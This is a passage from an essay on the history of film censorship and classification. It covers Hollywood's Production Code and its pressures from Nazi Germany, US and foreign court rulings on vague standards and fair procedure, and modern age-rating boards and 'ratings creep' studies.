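Foreign governments could go further than a boycott and ban a film from their countries. The Code already required fair treatment of other nations' institutions and "prominent people". Georg Gyssling, the German consul in Los Angeles from 1933, could invoke a stronger measure, a German regulation that let the government shut out a company for making an anti-German film anywhere in the world. He complained to the studios and to Breen about particular projects. In 1937 he wrote to actors in Universal's *The Road Back*, warning that Germany might ban their future films. The US government protested, and the German government told him to stop. A year later MGM removed the anti-Nazi material from *Three Comrades* after Breen warned that the script would cause trouble in Germany.

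Ben Urwand's *The Collaboration* (2013) argues that the studios worked with the Nazi government to protect their German sales, cutting films at Gyssling's request and abandoning others. One abandoned project was *The Mad Dog of Europe*, a 1933 script about Hitler's persecution of the Jews. Thomas Doherty, whose *Hollywood and Hitler* came out the same year, called Urwand's charge slanderous and ahistorical. He argues that to call the studios' conduct "collaboration" is to judge them by what people learned about the Nazis later. He also says that Hollywood avoided nearly all political controversy and that Warner Bros. had left Germany by the mid-1930s.

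The two historians disagree more about what to call the events than about what happened. According to a history by Flinders University Library, which holds copies of the association's files, studios appeased foreign governments for much of the decade to protect their sales. They accommodated Britain as well as Germany, showing married couples in single beds because British censors insisted on it. That supports Doherty, but a policy of offending no government helps whichever government has the most to hide. Breen's prejudices also make it harder to treat *The Mad Dog of Europe* as a routine case, since Maltby describes Breen's letters to fellow Catholics as virulently anti-Semitic.

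Breen's official letters make the argument harder to settle because they mixed different kinds of objection. In August 1939 he wrote to Columbia about the script that became *His Girl Friday*. He wanted the word "lousy" removed under the Code, and warned that Britain would reject an insane character and that the story might offend journalists. A studio could easily mistake a prediction about foreign censors for a rule of the Code.

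In July 1938 the Justice Department sued the major studios under antitrust law, alleging among other things that they used the Code to keep controversial subjects off the screen. An internal inquiry at the association then urged Breen's office to separate its rulings under the Code from its advice. Officials still had doubts about *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*, which Warner released in 1939, but expressed them much more carefully. Maltby attributes this caution more to the lawsuit than to any change in public opinion.

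### How the Code collapsed

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in the same lawsuit, and over the next several years they had to sell or split off their theatres. The new owners had less reason to refuse a film without a seal. The Code was also supposed to keep government censors away, and they became less of a threat after *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) gave films constitutional protection.

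Otto Preminger tested the new conditions with *The Moon Is Blue* (1953), a comedy in which a young woman goes home with an architect, talks at length about seduction and virginity, and remains a virgin. He proposes the next day. Breen refused a seal because of the film's "unacceptably light attitude" to these subjects. The *New York Times* film critic thought it as moral as a Sunday school book. Breen and the critic agreed about what happened in the film but disagreed about its attitude. Tests that judge values make this kind of disagreement likely.

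United Artists temporarily left the trade association to avoid the fine and released the film anyway. Three state boards banned it and four passed it. Many cinemas refused to show it, so the seal still had some influence, but the film broke records where it played. Two years later Preminger and United Artists released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about drug addiction, in the same way.

By then Breen had retired, and his successor, Geoffrey Shurlock, was more willing to bargain. *Tea and Sympathy*, a Broadway success, was about a boy whose schoolmates suspect he is homosexual and a housemaster's wife who sleeps with him to reassure him. The Code banned any hint of "sex perversion", and the plot also presented adultery as a kindness. Shurlock approved a script in August 1955 after the studio removed the word "queer" and added a letter in which the wife says she did wrong. One historian speculates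 that he gave way because more unsealed films would have destroyed his remaining authority. The Legion was harder to satisfy and had the actress record a more repentant version of the letter.

The association revised the Code in December 1956. It dropped the ban on interracial relationships and allowed films about drugs and abortion, within limits, but kept the ban on homosexuality. A *New York Times* reporter doubted that audiences would notice much difference, because the office had been interpreting the old text more and more liberally for years.

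### Did the text or the power change first?

In 1934 the power to enforce the code changed before its principles did. Breen enforced the principles the studios had adopted four years earlier, but without the jury and with the cinemas' support.

Breen's office began to apply the Code more generously while its power was still intact. In April 1934 MGM dropped its plan to film *The Postman Always Rings Twice*, a novel about adultery and murder, after Breen and Hays both urged it to. Stars and Letters (2014), a blog of film correspondence, reports that the office approved a version in May 1945, after the studio removed some elements. Breen was still in charge, the rules on adultery and murder had hardly changed, and the studios still owned their cinemas. The sale of the cinemas then made it practical to defy the office, and the main revision of the Code came years after that.

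The exact rules were harder to reinterpret. A ban on the word "damn" left no room for a generous reading, so on 1 November 1939 the association amended it to allow some literary quotations, a few weeks before Clark Gable said the word at the end of *Gone with the Wind*. The office likewise refused to pass films about drug addiction until the association rewrote that rule. *Tea and Sympathy* was an exception, because the office passed it while the text still forbade its subject. But the interpretation of the general principles mostly changed while their wording stayed the same, so a film-maker who studied only the published Code would have missed the change.

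*The Pawnbroker*, about a Holocaust survivor in Harlem, broke the explicit ban on nudity. The office refused it a seal, but in 1965 the association's board overruled the decision, called the film a special case and asked only for shorter nude scenes. The Legion condemned it. The association rewrote the Code the following year. *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, a website that sets the successive versions side by side, omits the 1966 text from the comparison because so much had changed. In 1968 the association replaced the Code with age ratings.

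## 1952 to 1996: courts test vague standards and demand fair procedure

For 37 years after *Mutual Film*, American censors could rely on Justice McKenna's view that experience gives words like "moral" a precise meaning. The Supreme Court abandoned that view in 1952. Over the next sixteen years, it told censors how quickly to decide, who had to prove what, and when to involve a judge. Courts in India, Europe and South Korea later faced the same questions, and some disagreed with the American rulings.

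### *The Miracle* and the word "sacrilegious"

Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle* is a forty-minute Italian film about a simple-minded woman who herds goats. She meets a stranger and takes him for Saint Joseph. He gives her wine and, the film implies, rapes her. When she discovers she is pregnant, she believes the child comes from God. The villagers torment her, and she gives birth alone in a church.

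New York's film censors licensed the film in November 1950. The Legion of Decency then attacked it, and priests at St. Patrick's Cathedral read out Cardinal Spellman's condemnation at every mass. The Board of Regents, which ran the state's education department and its film censors, received hundreds of letters on both sides. In February 1951 the Regents watched the film, declared it "sacrilegious", one of the grounds for refusal in state law, and withdrew the licence.

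The distributor won unanimously in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). Justice Clark held that the First Amendment protects films, even those made for profit. New York's highest court had called the meaning of "sacrilegious" simple, saying that no film could treat a religion with "contempt, mockery, scorn and ridicule". Clark thought this left the censor "adrift upon a boundless sea" of conflicting religious views, where he would probably follow "the most vocal and powerful orthodoxies". A better definition would not have met Clark's other objection, that protecting religions from views they dislike is not a good enough reason for a state to impose prior restraint.

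Justice Frankfurter, who agreed with the result, looked for evidence that "sacrilegious" had a settled meaning. He found that most dictionaries confined sacrilege to robbing churches or abusing sacred objects, neither of which occurred in *The Miracle*. Only three of about fifty reported appeals to the New York Regents concerned sacrilege, and in those the Regents announced whether the film was sacrilegious without describing what was in it. Even if experience does make words precise, the public could not have learned what "sacrilegious" meant from these rulings.

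Even the Vatican was divided over the film. Its newspaper's critic reviewed it twice and, despite some moral objections, never called it sacrilegious, while the Vatican's film office condemned it as "an abominable profanation". If one church could not agree, a New York official had little chance of finding a meaning of "sacrilegious" that all religions would accept.

Courts soon struck down other standards. Justice Marshall later listed them in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968), including "immoral", "tend to corrupt morals" and, in 1954, the Ohio wording that McKenna had approved. A state court struck down Pennsylvania's standard in 1956. But the Supreme Court explained its decisions hardly better than the Regents had. It rejected New York's use of "immoral" in a single line that cited *Burstyn*, a case about a different word. The states had to guess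 what wording would pass.

### *Lady Chatterley's Lover*: a clear rule against an idea

In 1954, New York's legislature defined an "immoral" film as one that was mainly erotic or pornographic, that portrayed acts of sexual immorality, or that presented such acts "as desirable, acceptable or proper patterns of behavior". The state's censors then asked for cuts to three scenes in a film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. When the distributor appealed, the Regents objected to the film's whole theme because it presented adultery as desirable. New York's highest court upheld them by four votes to three, although all seven judges agreed that the film was not obscene.

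In *Kingsley International Pictures Corp. v. Regents* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a ban on a film where the only objection was its sympathetic treatment of adultery. All nine justices voted to overturn the ban, but they wrote six separate opinions explaining why.

Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted the state court's reading that the law required New York to refuse any film that approved of adultery, however decent the portrayal. The state argued that the film contradicted its citizens' morals, religion and criminal law, since adultery was a crime in New York. Stewart replied that the Constitution protects more than ideas that are "conventional or shared by a majority". A state may punish adulterers, but it may not ban a film for suggesting that adultery is sometimes right, so long as the film does not incite anyone to commit it.

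Stewart read the rule as a ban on an idea, namely approval of adultery. He did not call it vague, and on his reading it wasn't, so New York could not have saved it by drafting it more precisely.

Justice Clark did think the rule vague. He pointed out that three of his colleagues saw only a "somewhat unusual, and rather pathetic" love triangle, while at least three New York judges saw a film that recommended adultery. In his view, a rule that divided experienced judges so sharply gave the censor "a roving commission" to apply his own beliefs. Clark would have accepted a ban on films that portrayed "acts of sexual immorality", because censors would then judge what a film showed rather than what it taught. The distinction is useful, but his example blurs it, because censors would still have to decide whether the acts shown were immoral.

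Justice Black had not watched the film and thought the Court was an especially unsuitable board of censors. He noted that the New York judges objected to the film because it made adultery too alluring, while D. H. Lawrence, who wrote the novel, had wanted to censor only work that made sex ugly.

### The *Freedman* requirements

Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, challenged the procedure instead by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without sending it to Maryland's censors. According to MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland*, it was an unobjectionable French film about revolution in Ireland, and he and its distributor meant to create a test case. The state prosecuted him, though it admitted that it would have licensed the film. Because the Supreme Court had narrowly held in 1961 that a city could demand to see films in advance, Freedman argued only that Maryland's procedure would suppress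 lawful films.

Maryland's board had no deadline. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and prove the board wrong, and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that recorded the timing, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final ruling in his favor. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in all three reported cases. That is a small sample, and exhibitors presumably appealed when they expected to win, so it does not show how often the board was wrong.

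Few people had a reason to find out. As Justice Brennan explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema stands to earn too little from one film to pay for a long lawsuit. A distributor could simply show it elsewhere, since only four states and a handful of cities still had active censorship. The board's mistakes would therefore usually stand. Brennan also doubted that its members would correct themselves, "because the censor's business is to censor". A state could keep its board only if it met these requirements:

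- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any temporary ban may last only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound court decision.
- The courts must give a final decision promptly.

*Freedman* required a board that did nothing to let the film be shown, while Maryland's old law had kept such films off the screen.

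Brennan set no number of days because he wanted states to fit their deadlines to how cinemas scheduled films. As a model, he mentioned New York's law on obscene books, which provided for a hearing one day after the two sides set out their dispute and a ruling within two days after the hearing ended. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chicago's ordinance, which allowed 50 to 57 days to pass before the city went to court. Justices Black and Douglas would have abolished film censorship even if it was quick.

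Film censorship could continue under the courts' procedural requirements. The boards in New York, Virginia and Kansas closed within two years, but Maryland wrote deadlines into its law and kept its board until 1981.

### Rhode Island's lists

Officials can avoid the procedure required for a ban by never formally banning anything. Rhode Island had tried this with books and magazines. In 1956 its legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The nine unpaid members had no power to forbid a sale, but they voted on which publications were "objectionable" for people under 18. They then wrote to the distributor to ask for his cooperation and tell him that the police had the list. They usually also reminded him that the Commission could recommend prosecution.

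The distributor Max Silverstein & Sons received at least 35 of these notices. A policeman usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm had stopped filling orders for the listed books, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. The best-selling novel *Peyton Place* was on the list.

Four publishers sued. The state argued that the Commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), Justice Brennan called this argument naive, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The listing also stopped adults from buying the books, several of which the state's attorney general admitted were not obscene. The publishers got no hearing before a book was listed and no review afterwards, and the Commission never told them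 whether it thought a book was obscene or merely bad for the young.

Brennan saw that the publishers had to bring the case themselves because a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to fight for them. A platform that carries millions of people's posts has even less reason to fight for one of them, so it is easy to pressure in the same way.

Brennan said that the ruling still allowed police to talk to a distributor in good faith about how to obey the law. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought that the Commission should be free to publish its opinion of any book if it stopped writing as though it could give orders. A distributor who disagreed, he thought, could ask a court to decide. That remedy would have suited a large publisher with lawyers better than a wholesaler who was being visited by the police.

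### Dallas: good procedure, vague rule

Dallas adopted a film-rating ordinance in 1965 with a deadline for nearly every step.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Board acts on the exhibitor's proposed rating, or the rating stands | 5 days |
| After viewing the film, the Board issues its own rating | 2 days |
| The exhibitor objects | 2 days |
| The Board asks a court to enforce its rating | 3 days |
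| The court holds a hearing | 5 days |
| With no court order, the Board's rating lapses | 10 days after the objection |

The city rated some films "not suitable for young persons" rather than banning them, and children under 16 could then see them only with a parent, guardian or spouse. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that the city's procedure violated *Freedman*, since the trial court had ruled nine days after the Board did.

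The wording of the standard was much worse. The ordinance required the Board to restrict any film likely to encourage crime, delinquency or "sexual promiscuity" among the young, and to assume a film would do this whenever it would probably give young people the impression that such conduct was "profitable, desirable, acceptable, respectable, praiseworthy or commonly accepted". Although the standard was worded as a harm test, in practice the Board was applying a value test, because nobody had to show that a film would make any teenager behave differently.

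In the case that reached the Supreme Court, five of the Board's nine members watched the comedy *Viva Maria*, but eight voted to restrict it, without giving reasons. In court, a clergyman and a lawyer from the Board objected to scenes that went against "acceptable and approved behavior". They conceded that the film only implied promiscuity and that seeing it depended on the viewer's imagination. They also conceded that sacrilege, which the ordinance did not mention, might have influenced the vote. The trial judge watched the film too and thought "two or three features" unsuitable, but when he was asked to make findings, he said he was too busy.

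In *Interstate Circuit*, Justice Marshall struck down the standard. He wrote that "sexual promiscuity" could cover any sexual contact outside marriage, depending on the moral views of whoever applied it. A film-maker who could not tell what the words meant might play safe and make only innocuous films. Marshall rejected the city's three defences: that it only rated films, that it wanted to protect children, and that a judge looked at each case afresh. Even fast, independent review cannot fix a vague standard, because the judge can apply only his own opinion, as the judge in this case had done.

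Harlan, the only dissenter, thought the Court was asking Dallas for more precision than it could manage itself. He had counted 55 separate opinions in its 13 main obscenity cases since 1957. His point is a good one, and it applies to anyone who hopes to solve the problem by writing longer definitions. But the Court did not demand perfect precision. MTSU's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas (1968)* notes that on the same day, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld a law against giving minors harmful material. That law defined "harmful to minors" in terms taken from the Court's own obscenity tests. A legislature could therefore keep some material from children if the law described that material.

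### India keeps its censors

K. A. Abbas, a journalist and film-maker, made a sixteen-minute documentary about rich and poor in four Indian cities. It included a short, blurred passage shot in Bombay's red-light district. The censors restricted the film to adults. On appeal, the central government offered a certificate for all ages if he removed shots of a woman closing a window, some bare knees and money changing hands. Abbas went to the Supreme Court of India. After the judges watched the film, the government dropped its demand for cuts, but he continued the case to challenge the censorship system.

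In *K. A. Abbas vs. The Union of India* (1970), Chief Justice Hidayatullah of the Supreme Court of India upheld prior censorship. Unlike the First Amendment, the Indian constitution expressly allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech to protect decency and morality. He also believed, much as McKenna had, that films stir people more deeply than books or speeches, and that children imitate them.

He agreed that a law would be void if it left people in "a boundless sea of uncertainty", an image close to the one Clark had used. But he found no such problem in the government's directions to its censors, which warned against "scenes suggestive of immorality" and "class hatred". He held that the average person understood these phrases and that nobody could make them more definite. Abbas had reason to doubt this, since his film was about class and the government had changed its mind about it twice.

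The Supreme Court of India did find that the directions failed to protect art, so censors treated a serious scene about prostitution like a vulgar one. Hidayatullah wanted them to include guidance on this. The government also promised a time limit for decisions and appeals to a court or independent tribunal instead of its own officials. The court recorded the petition as "allowed", though Abbas had lost on the main question. India thus rejected the American view of vague standards but accepted part of the American view of procedure. Parliament did not legislate for the tribunal until 1981, and Indian film-makers were still fighting the censors in 2026.

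### Blasphemy in Strasbourg, pre-screening in Seoul

The European Court of Human Rights considered a question similar to the one in *Burstyn* and reached the opposite conclusion. Nigel Wingrove directed *Visions of Ecstasy*, an 18-minute video with no dialogue in which Saint Teresa of Avila has erotic fantasies, some of them about the crucified Christ. Nobody could legally sell a video in Britain without a certificate, and in 1989 the British board refused one because it thought a jury would find the video blasphemous. An appeals committee upheld the refusal by three votes to two.

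In *Wingrove v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European judges upheld the refusal by seven votes to two. They accepted that blasphemy is hard to define precisely and concluded that national authorities therefore need some flexibility. They said that prior restraint calls for special scrutiny, but gave states more latitude over offence to religious belief than over political speech, partly because European countries share no common idea of what religious respect requires.

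English blasphemy law protected only Christianity and defined the offence as "contemptuous, reviling, scurrilous or ludicrous" treatment of God, Christ, the Bible or the Church of England's forms of worship. That is hardly more exact than New York's "contempt, mockery, scorn and ridicule", so the wording does little to explain why the two courts disagreed. The American justices took disagreement about religion as a reason to keep officials out of it, while the European judges took it as a reason to leave the decision to each country. Their ruling allowed states to refuse such works but did not require them to. Britain abolished blasphemy as an offence in England and Wales in 2008, and the board passed the video uncut for adults in 2012.

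South Korea's Constitutional Court went further than the Americans on procedure. The country's constitution forbids censorship outright, but the Motion Pictures Act required film-makers to submit every film to an ethics committee before showing it. On 4 October 1996 the court struck down this requirement. It defined censorship as a system in which people must submit their work in advance, an administrative body examines the content, and the state can stop them from showing anything the body has not approved. Although the committee's members were private citizens, the court treated the committee as part of the government because the state had created it and the culture minister appointed its members.

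Under this definition, a board that could keep a film off the screen would be unlawful in Korea even if its standards were clear and it met every requirement in *Freedman*, including quick decisions. The court still allowed the state to rate films by age before release. In 2001, however, it ruled that the new ratings board's power to postpone a rating was also censorship. The board could postpone a rating for up to three months at a time, as often as it liked, and no cinema could show a film until it was rated.

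## 1968 to 2025: boards turn from cutting films to rating them

Early censors had to decide whether anyone should see a film, but age ratings let a board decide who should, so a scene that would terrify a six-year-old can stay in for adults. Hollywood replaced the Production Code with age ratings in 1968. The British board had begun the change earlier and made it more gradually.

### The British test of 1948

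In 1948 Arthur Watkins, a Home Office official who also wrote successful plays, became the British board's secretary. The board had never had a written code like Hollywood's. Watkins and its president, Sir Sidney Harris, gave it new terms of reference, which the BBFC prints in its history. Examiners had to ask:

- whether a story, incident or piece of dialogue might "impair the moral standards of the public", for instance by excusing vice or crime
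- whether it would offend "reasonably minded cinema audiences"
- what effect it would have on children

This was still a value test, much like the opening of Hollywood's Code, because a film that excuses adultery fails on moral standards whoever is watching. The phrase "reasonably minded" at least meant examiners were supposed to consider the audience's feelings as well as their own, though they had to guess what the audience felt.

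Examiners had no good way to act on the question about children. The board's certificates were U, A and, since 1932, an advisory H for horror. None kept children out, although some councils barred them from H films. An examiner who thought a film suitable for adults but too frightening for children could either cut it for everyone or let children see it too. According to the BBFC, people increasingly wanted an adults-only category, partly to protect children and partly so that film-makers could treat adult subjects in an adult way. The board created one, the X certificate, in 1951.

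### Asking the public

The board has published guidelines since 2000 and now revises them every four or five years after a public consultation. More than 10,000 people took part in the 2013 consultation. Tony Prosser, of the University of Bristol Law School, reports that the resulting guidelines gave more weight to a film's theme and tone. The consultation also showed that complaints can misrepresent what most viewers think. The ghost story *The Woman in Black* had drawn more complaints than any other film in four years, yet BBFC (2014) reported that 89% of viewers supported the film's 12A rating, which admits children under 12 only with an adult.

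The latest consultation, in 2023, involved 12,000 people. The research company We Are Family ran an online survey, focus groups, film screenings and "film parties" where teenagers watched with their friends. Participants discussed sexual violence in a separate online group so that they could talk more openly. The material included 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* describes the main changes, which took effect on 1 May 2024.

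| Content | What people told the board | What the board changed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | More concern than before, at every age rating | Intense scenes may get a higher rating |
| Sex scenes at 12A | Too long and too detailed | Similar scenes are now more likely to get a 15 |
| Sex references between 15 and 18 | Little concern about some of them, especially in comedy | More lenient |
| Cannabis at 12A | Slightly more acceptance | More lenient if brief and not glamorised |
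| Solvent misuse | The old policy was too cautious | More lenient |
| Insults such as "bitch" | Parents feared that children would repeat them | May get a higher rating |

When the board announced these changes, it mentioned expert advice only for solvents. The parents' fear about insults is a testable claim about harm, but the board acted because parents believed it. The board mostly treats public opinion as the standard, including opinion about what is harmful. That is a defensible way to run a value test, and 87% of parents and carers say they agree with the board's ratings all or most of the time.

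This figure is partly circular. British parents learn what a 12A film contains by watching 12A films, and the board then asks them whether a film belongs at 12A, so some of their agreement is probably familiarity. They did ask for changes in both directions, though, so they were not simply repeating what they were used to. In the Good Governance Institute's *Changing with the times*, the board calls the changes "relatively minimal".

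### "Reasonable adults" and "the public good"

Australia and New Zealand have put their tests into law. Australia's National Classification Code, which its Classification Board reprints in its 2024–25 annual report, begins with the principle that adults should be able to read, hear, see and play what they want. The Board must still refuse to classify some films, which makes them illegal to sell or show. These include films that treat sex, drugs, crime, cruelty, violence or "revolting or abhorrent phenomena" in a way that seriously offends against the "morality, decency and propriety generally accepted by reasonable adults", films that give instruction in crime, and films that depict children in a way likely to offend a reasonable adult.

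The rule about reasonable adults is a value test, since a film could fail it even with proof that it had hurt nobody. Films that pass get a rating based on the impact of six elements: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. The scale runs from "very mild" for G to "high" for R 18+. Australia therefore still decides whether a few extreme works should be shown at all, but for the rest it decides who should see them.

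New Zealand's wording is closer to a harm test. Under the *Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993*, a work is "objectionable" if it deals with matters "such as sex, horror, crime, cruelty, or violence" in a way that makes its availability "likely to be injurious to the public good". A 2006 booklet from the country's censor, the Office of Film and Literature Classification, describes a long shift from protecting the social order to protecting individuals. It quotes the 1916 law, which required the censor to refuse anything "undesirable in the public interest".

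"Injurious to the public good" isn't obviously any more precise than that, but the 1993 Act follows it with more specific lists. Anything that promotes or supports the sexual exploitation of children, torture or a few other practices is objectionable with no need to show injury. For all other works, the censor must give particular weight to things like sexual violence or the suggestion that some class of people is inherently inferior. The censor must also consider the work's artistic or educational merit, its likely audience and its dominant effect as a whole.

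In 2000 New Zealand's Court of Appeal limited what the test could cover. In *Living Word Distributors v. Human Rights Action Group*, it overturned the review board's ban on two Christian videos hostile to gay rights. The court read "sex, horror, crime, cruelty, or violence" as a list of activities, so a video that expressed an opinion about homosexuality did not fall under the Act merely because the opinion was offensive. The clause about inferior classes of people mattered only for works already within the list. In the *Lady Chatterley* case, Justice Clark had suggested a similar distinction between what a film shows and what it teaches. On this reading, New Zealand's censor could not ban a film simply for approving of adultery.

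In 2005 New Zealand's parliament allowed age limits on works with highly offensive language, but only if the language was likely to cause "serious harm" to people under the age limit.

Australia is now debating whether to move the same way. The Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025), a review by outside researchers, recommends weighing community concern against research on actual harms, under the heading "Improved reliance on evidence over morality". It also says sex scenes involving anyone other than a man and a woman are "often automatically considered higher impact". In its response, the Classification Board (2026) maintained that it applies the guidelines consistently whichever community a film portrays. Comparing the Board's ratings of closely matched scenes would show which claim is correct.

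The Board accepted in principle that it should consider evidence of harm, but warned that relying on such evidence alone might give audiences less protection, including from extremely violent material. This can only be true if the Board restricts some material that research has not shown to be harmful, which a supporter of value tests would not object to.

### How the review boards work

When New Zealand's review board reconsiders an age rating, it must examine the work again from the start, "without regard to" the first decision, and give written reasons for its own. The maker, publisher or distributor can apply for a review within 30 working days. Other people need permission from an official, who must now give it unless satisfied that a review would be against the public interest. While the case is pending, the board's president can restrict the work or withdraw it from circulation.

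After that, the parties can appeal to the High Court and then the Court of Appeal, but only on questions of law. This division of work makes sense because a second panel can correct one bad rating, but it applies the same vague words as the first. When a court decides what those words mean, its decision also affects later works, as in the dispute over the Christian videos.

Australia's Review Board meets only when someone applies for a review. It has a convenor, a deputy and three to eight other members. By law, the government is to consider how well the members represent the community. They serve for at most seven years. Members have included a schoolteacher who plays video games and an actor who is also a licensed private investigator.

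In 2024–25 the Review Board completed two reviews and changed neither rating. Paramount had challenged the MA 15+ rating of *Gladiator II*, which requires children under 15 to come with an adult. The campaigner Bernard Gaynor had challenged the rating of *Gender Queer*, a comic-book memoir, which the Review Board had to reconsider after a Federal Court judgment. In earlier years several bans on video games were reversed, including those on *Disco Elysium* and *RimWorld*, which the Classification Board had refused to classify because of references to drug use.

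Two reviews is very few, given that the Classification Board made 829 decisions that year. Approved software and trained industry staff made more than 400,000 others, nearly all of them ratings of computer games. The low number may mean that most ratings are acceptable, or that hardly anyone thinks a rating is worth challenging.

### *Snow White* and *Goldfinger*

A good way to test whether a board's standard has changed is to show it the same film again years later, and the same method works for AI models. Disney unintentionally ran this test on the British board with *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*. In 1938 the board rated the film A (more suitable for adults), even after cuts. In 1964 it rated the film U (for everyone), still with cuts, and in the 1980s it passed the uncut version as U.

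The board's standards must have changed, since the film had not. But the board published no guidelines until 2000, so Disney could not have looked up what had changed or when, and could only submit the film again.

ITV News' *Film censors to get tougher on violence and sex* (2024) reported that under the new guidelines the James Bond film *Goldfinger* could go from PG, which any child may see, to 12A. In this case the board rewrote its standard and announced when the new version would take effect, so a distributor who dislikes it can dispute its wording. When a board instead applies an existing standard in a new way, or has no written standard, critics first have to prove that anything has changed.

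### Ratings creep

Critics of the American ratings have tried to prove with statistics that there is "ratings creep", meaning that films with a given rating come to contain more violence, sex or swearing over time. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of Harvard did the first large study in 2004. They compared the official ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with descriptions of their content from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, two websites for parents.

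The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) reports that violence increased in films rated PG and PG-13, sexual content in those rated PG, PG-13 and R, and profanity in those rated PG-13 and R. (PG-13 cautions parents but admits any child, while R requires those under 17 to bring an adult.) The increases were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a small increase can be significant. Thompson and Yokota concluded that the raters had become more lenient and that a PG-13 film of 2003 might have been rated R in 1992.

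The researchers' examples were unconvincing. Thompson pointed out that *The Santa Clause 2* (2002), rated G for all ages, was more violent than *The Santa Clause* (1994), rated PG. The film critic SDG replied in *Ratings Creep?* that the first film shows Santa falling off a roof and apparently dying, and includes swearing, sexual jokes and a divorce. Thompson also compared *Forrest Gump*, rated PG-13 largely for sexual content, with the thriller *Minority Report*.

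SDG's more serious objection is that some of the apparent drift in the ratings may reflect changes in how the two websites recorded film content. The websites were new in the early 1990s, and their reviewers may have become more thorough. Screen It! acknowledged that it had begun to record religious profanity more carefully after readers complained.

He also found films that the raters later treated more strictly. Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* went from G to PG on re-release, and *Psycho* went from the equivalent of a PG to an R. These comparisons are a better test of changing standards than the Santa films because the film is the same both times, though a few re-releases are weak evidence of the overall trend. SDG thought that ratings creep was probably real in some areas, while standards had tightened in others.

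Later research supports him on that. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* examined how explicit the sex and violence were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006, and found ratings creep for violence but not for sex. A narrower study in 2013 counted the five-minute segments of popular films that contained gun violence. According to MPR News' *Study: PG-13 gun violence rivals that of R movies* (2013), the average PG-13 film had one such segment in 1985 and more than three in the years just before the study. Gun violence in R films had followed roughly the same trend. By 2012, PG-13 films had overtaken R films in gun violence, co-author Brad Bushman told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

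Rising averages do not prove that raters have become more lenient, because film-makers who once stayed well within the PG-13 limit may now go right up to it. To show creep, researchers need to find PG-13 films that would once have been rated R. The study of 855 films reports this for violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find* (2013) gives the example of *The Terminator*, rated R in 1984, and a more violent sequel that later got a PG-13.

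Jack Valenti, who created the ratings in 1968 and still ran the studios' trade association in 2004, called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society had stayed the same. He did not deny that films had changed, but he asked Esensten, in an interview in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, whether Americans still had "the same acceptability bar that existed 15 years ago".

This is a good reply if the standard is whatever parents accept. Ratings would then have to follow parents' views, and raters who kept to the limits of 1968 would have drifted from the standard. But Valenti would need evidence that parents had relaxed as much as the ratings had, and content scores cannot provide it. The reply also doesn't help a mother who relies on her memory of PG-13 films from ten years earlier, because she would have been misled whether the raters or other parents had changed.

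### The anonymous American raters

The studios' association, now called the Motion Picture Association, rates films through a panel of parents and keeps most of their names secret. Its survey report, *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings*, describes the aim of the ratings as reflecting parents' views on swearing, sex, violence, drugs and similar subjects. Submitting a film is voluntary, but many cinemas avoid unrated films and those rated NC-17, which bars everyone aged 17 and under.

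For *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006), the director Kirby Dick hired a private investigator, who followed and identified the raters. In the documentary, Dick accuses them of favouring the big studios that belong to the association. Matt Stone, a co-creator of *South Park*, says the raters gave his independent film *Orgazmo* an NC-17 and would not tell him what to cut. For the *South Park* film, which Paramount released, he says they sent detailed notes, and it got an R.

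Stone's story is consistent with the charge but cannot prove it, because it involves different films at different times. It does suggest a plausible way for bias to work. If two film-makers face the same limit but only one learns which seconds exceed it, that film-maker will get the better rating with much less effort.

A film-maker who disagrees with a rating can re-edit the film or go to an appeals board, which needs a two-thirds majority to overturn a rating. Most of the board's members come from film distributors and cinema companies, so they may be judging films that compete with their own, as the studio heads did on the Code's early juries. Dick appealed against the NC-17 for his own documentary and lost. At the time, appellants could not refer to similar scenes in other films, which made it almost impossible to argue that a rating was inconsistent.

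The association denied favouring its members and said that secrecy protects raters from pressure. The concern is reasonable, because a studio with a hundred million dollars at stake would have a strong reason to lobby them. But secrecy also hides any pressure that does reach the raters. In 2007 the association began to let appellants cite comparable scenes.

Joan Graves, who ran the ratings board, responded to the 2013 gun study by saying that its criticism did not come from parents. The association's own survey of 1,488 parents partly supports her. Reviewed's *MPAA Study* reports that 80% were extremely or very concerned about their children seeing graphic sex, against 64% for graphic violence, and that 72% thought the ratings gave good guidance on violence. Raters who are stricter about sex than violence therefore seem to share parents' priorities.

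Her critics wanted a different test. Daniel Romer, one of the researchers, argued that extreme gun violence should get an R, as sex does, because he was concerned about violence among young people. If research showed that screen violence does more damage than screen sex, Romer would want the ratings to change, but Graves could keep them as long as parents were satisfied.

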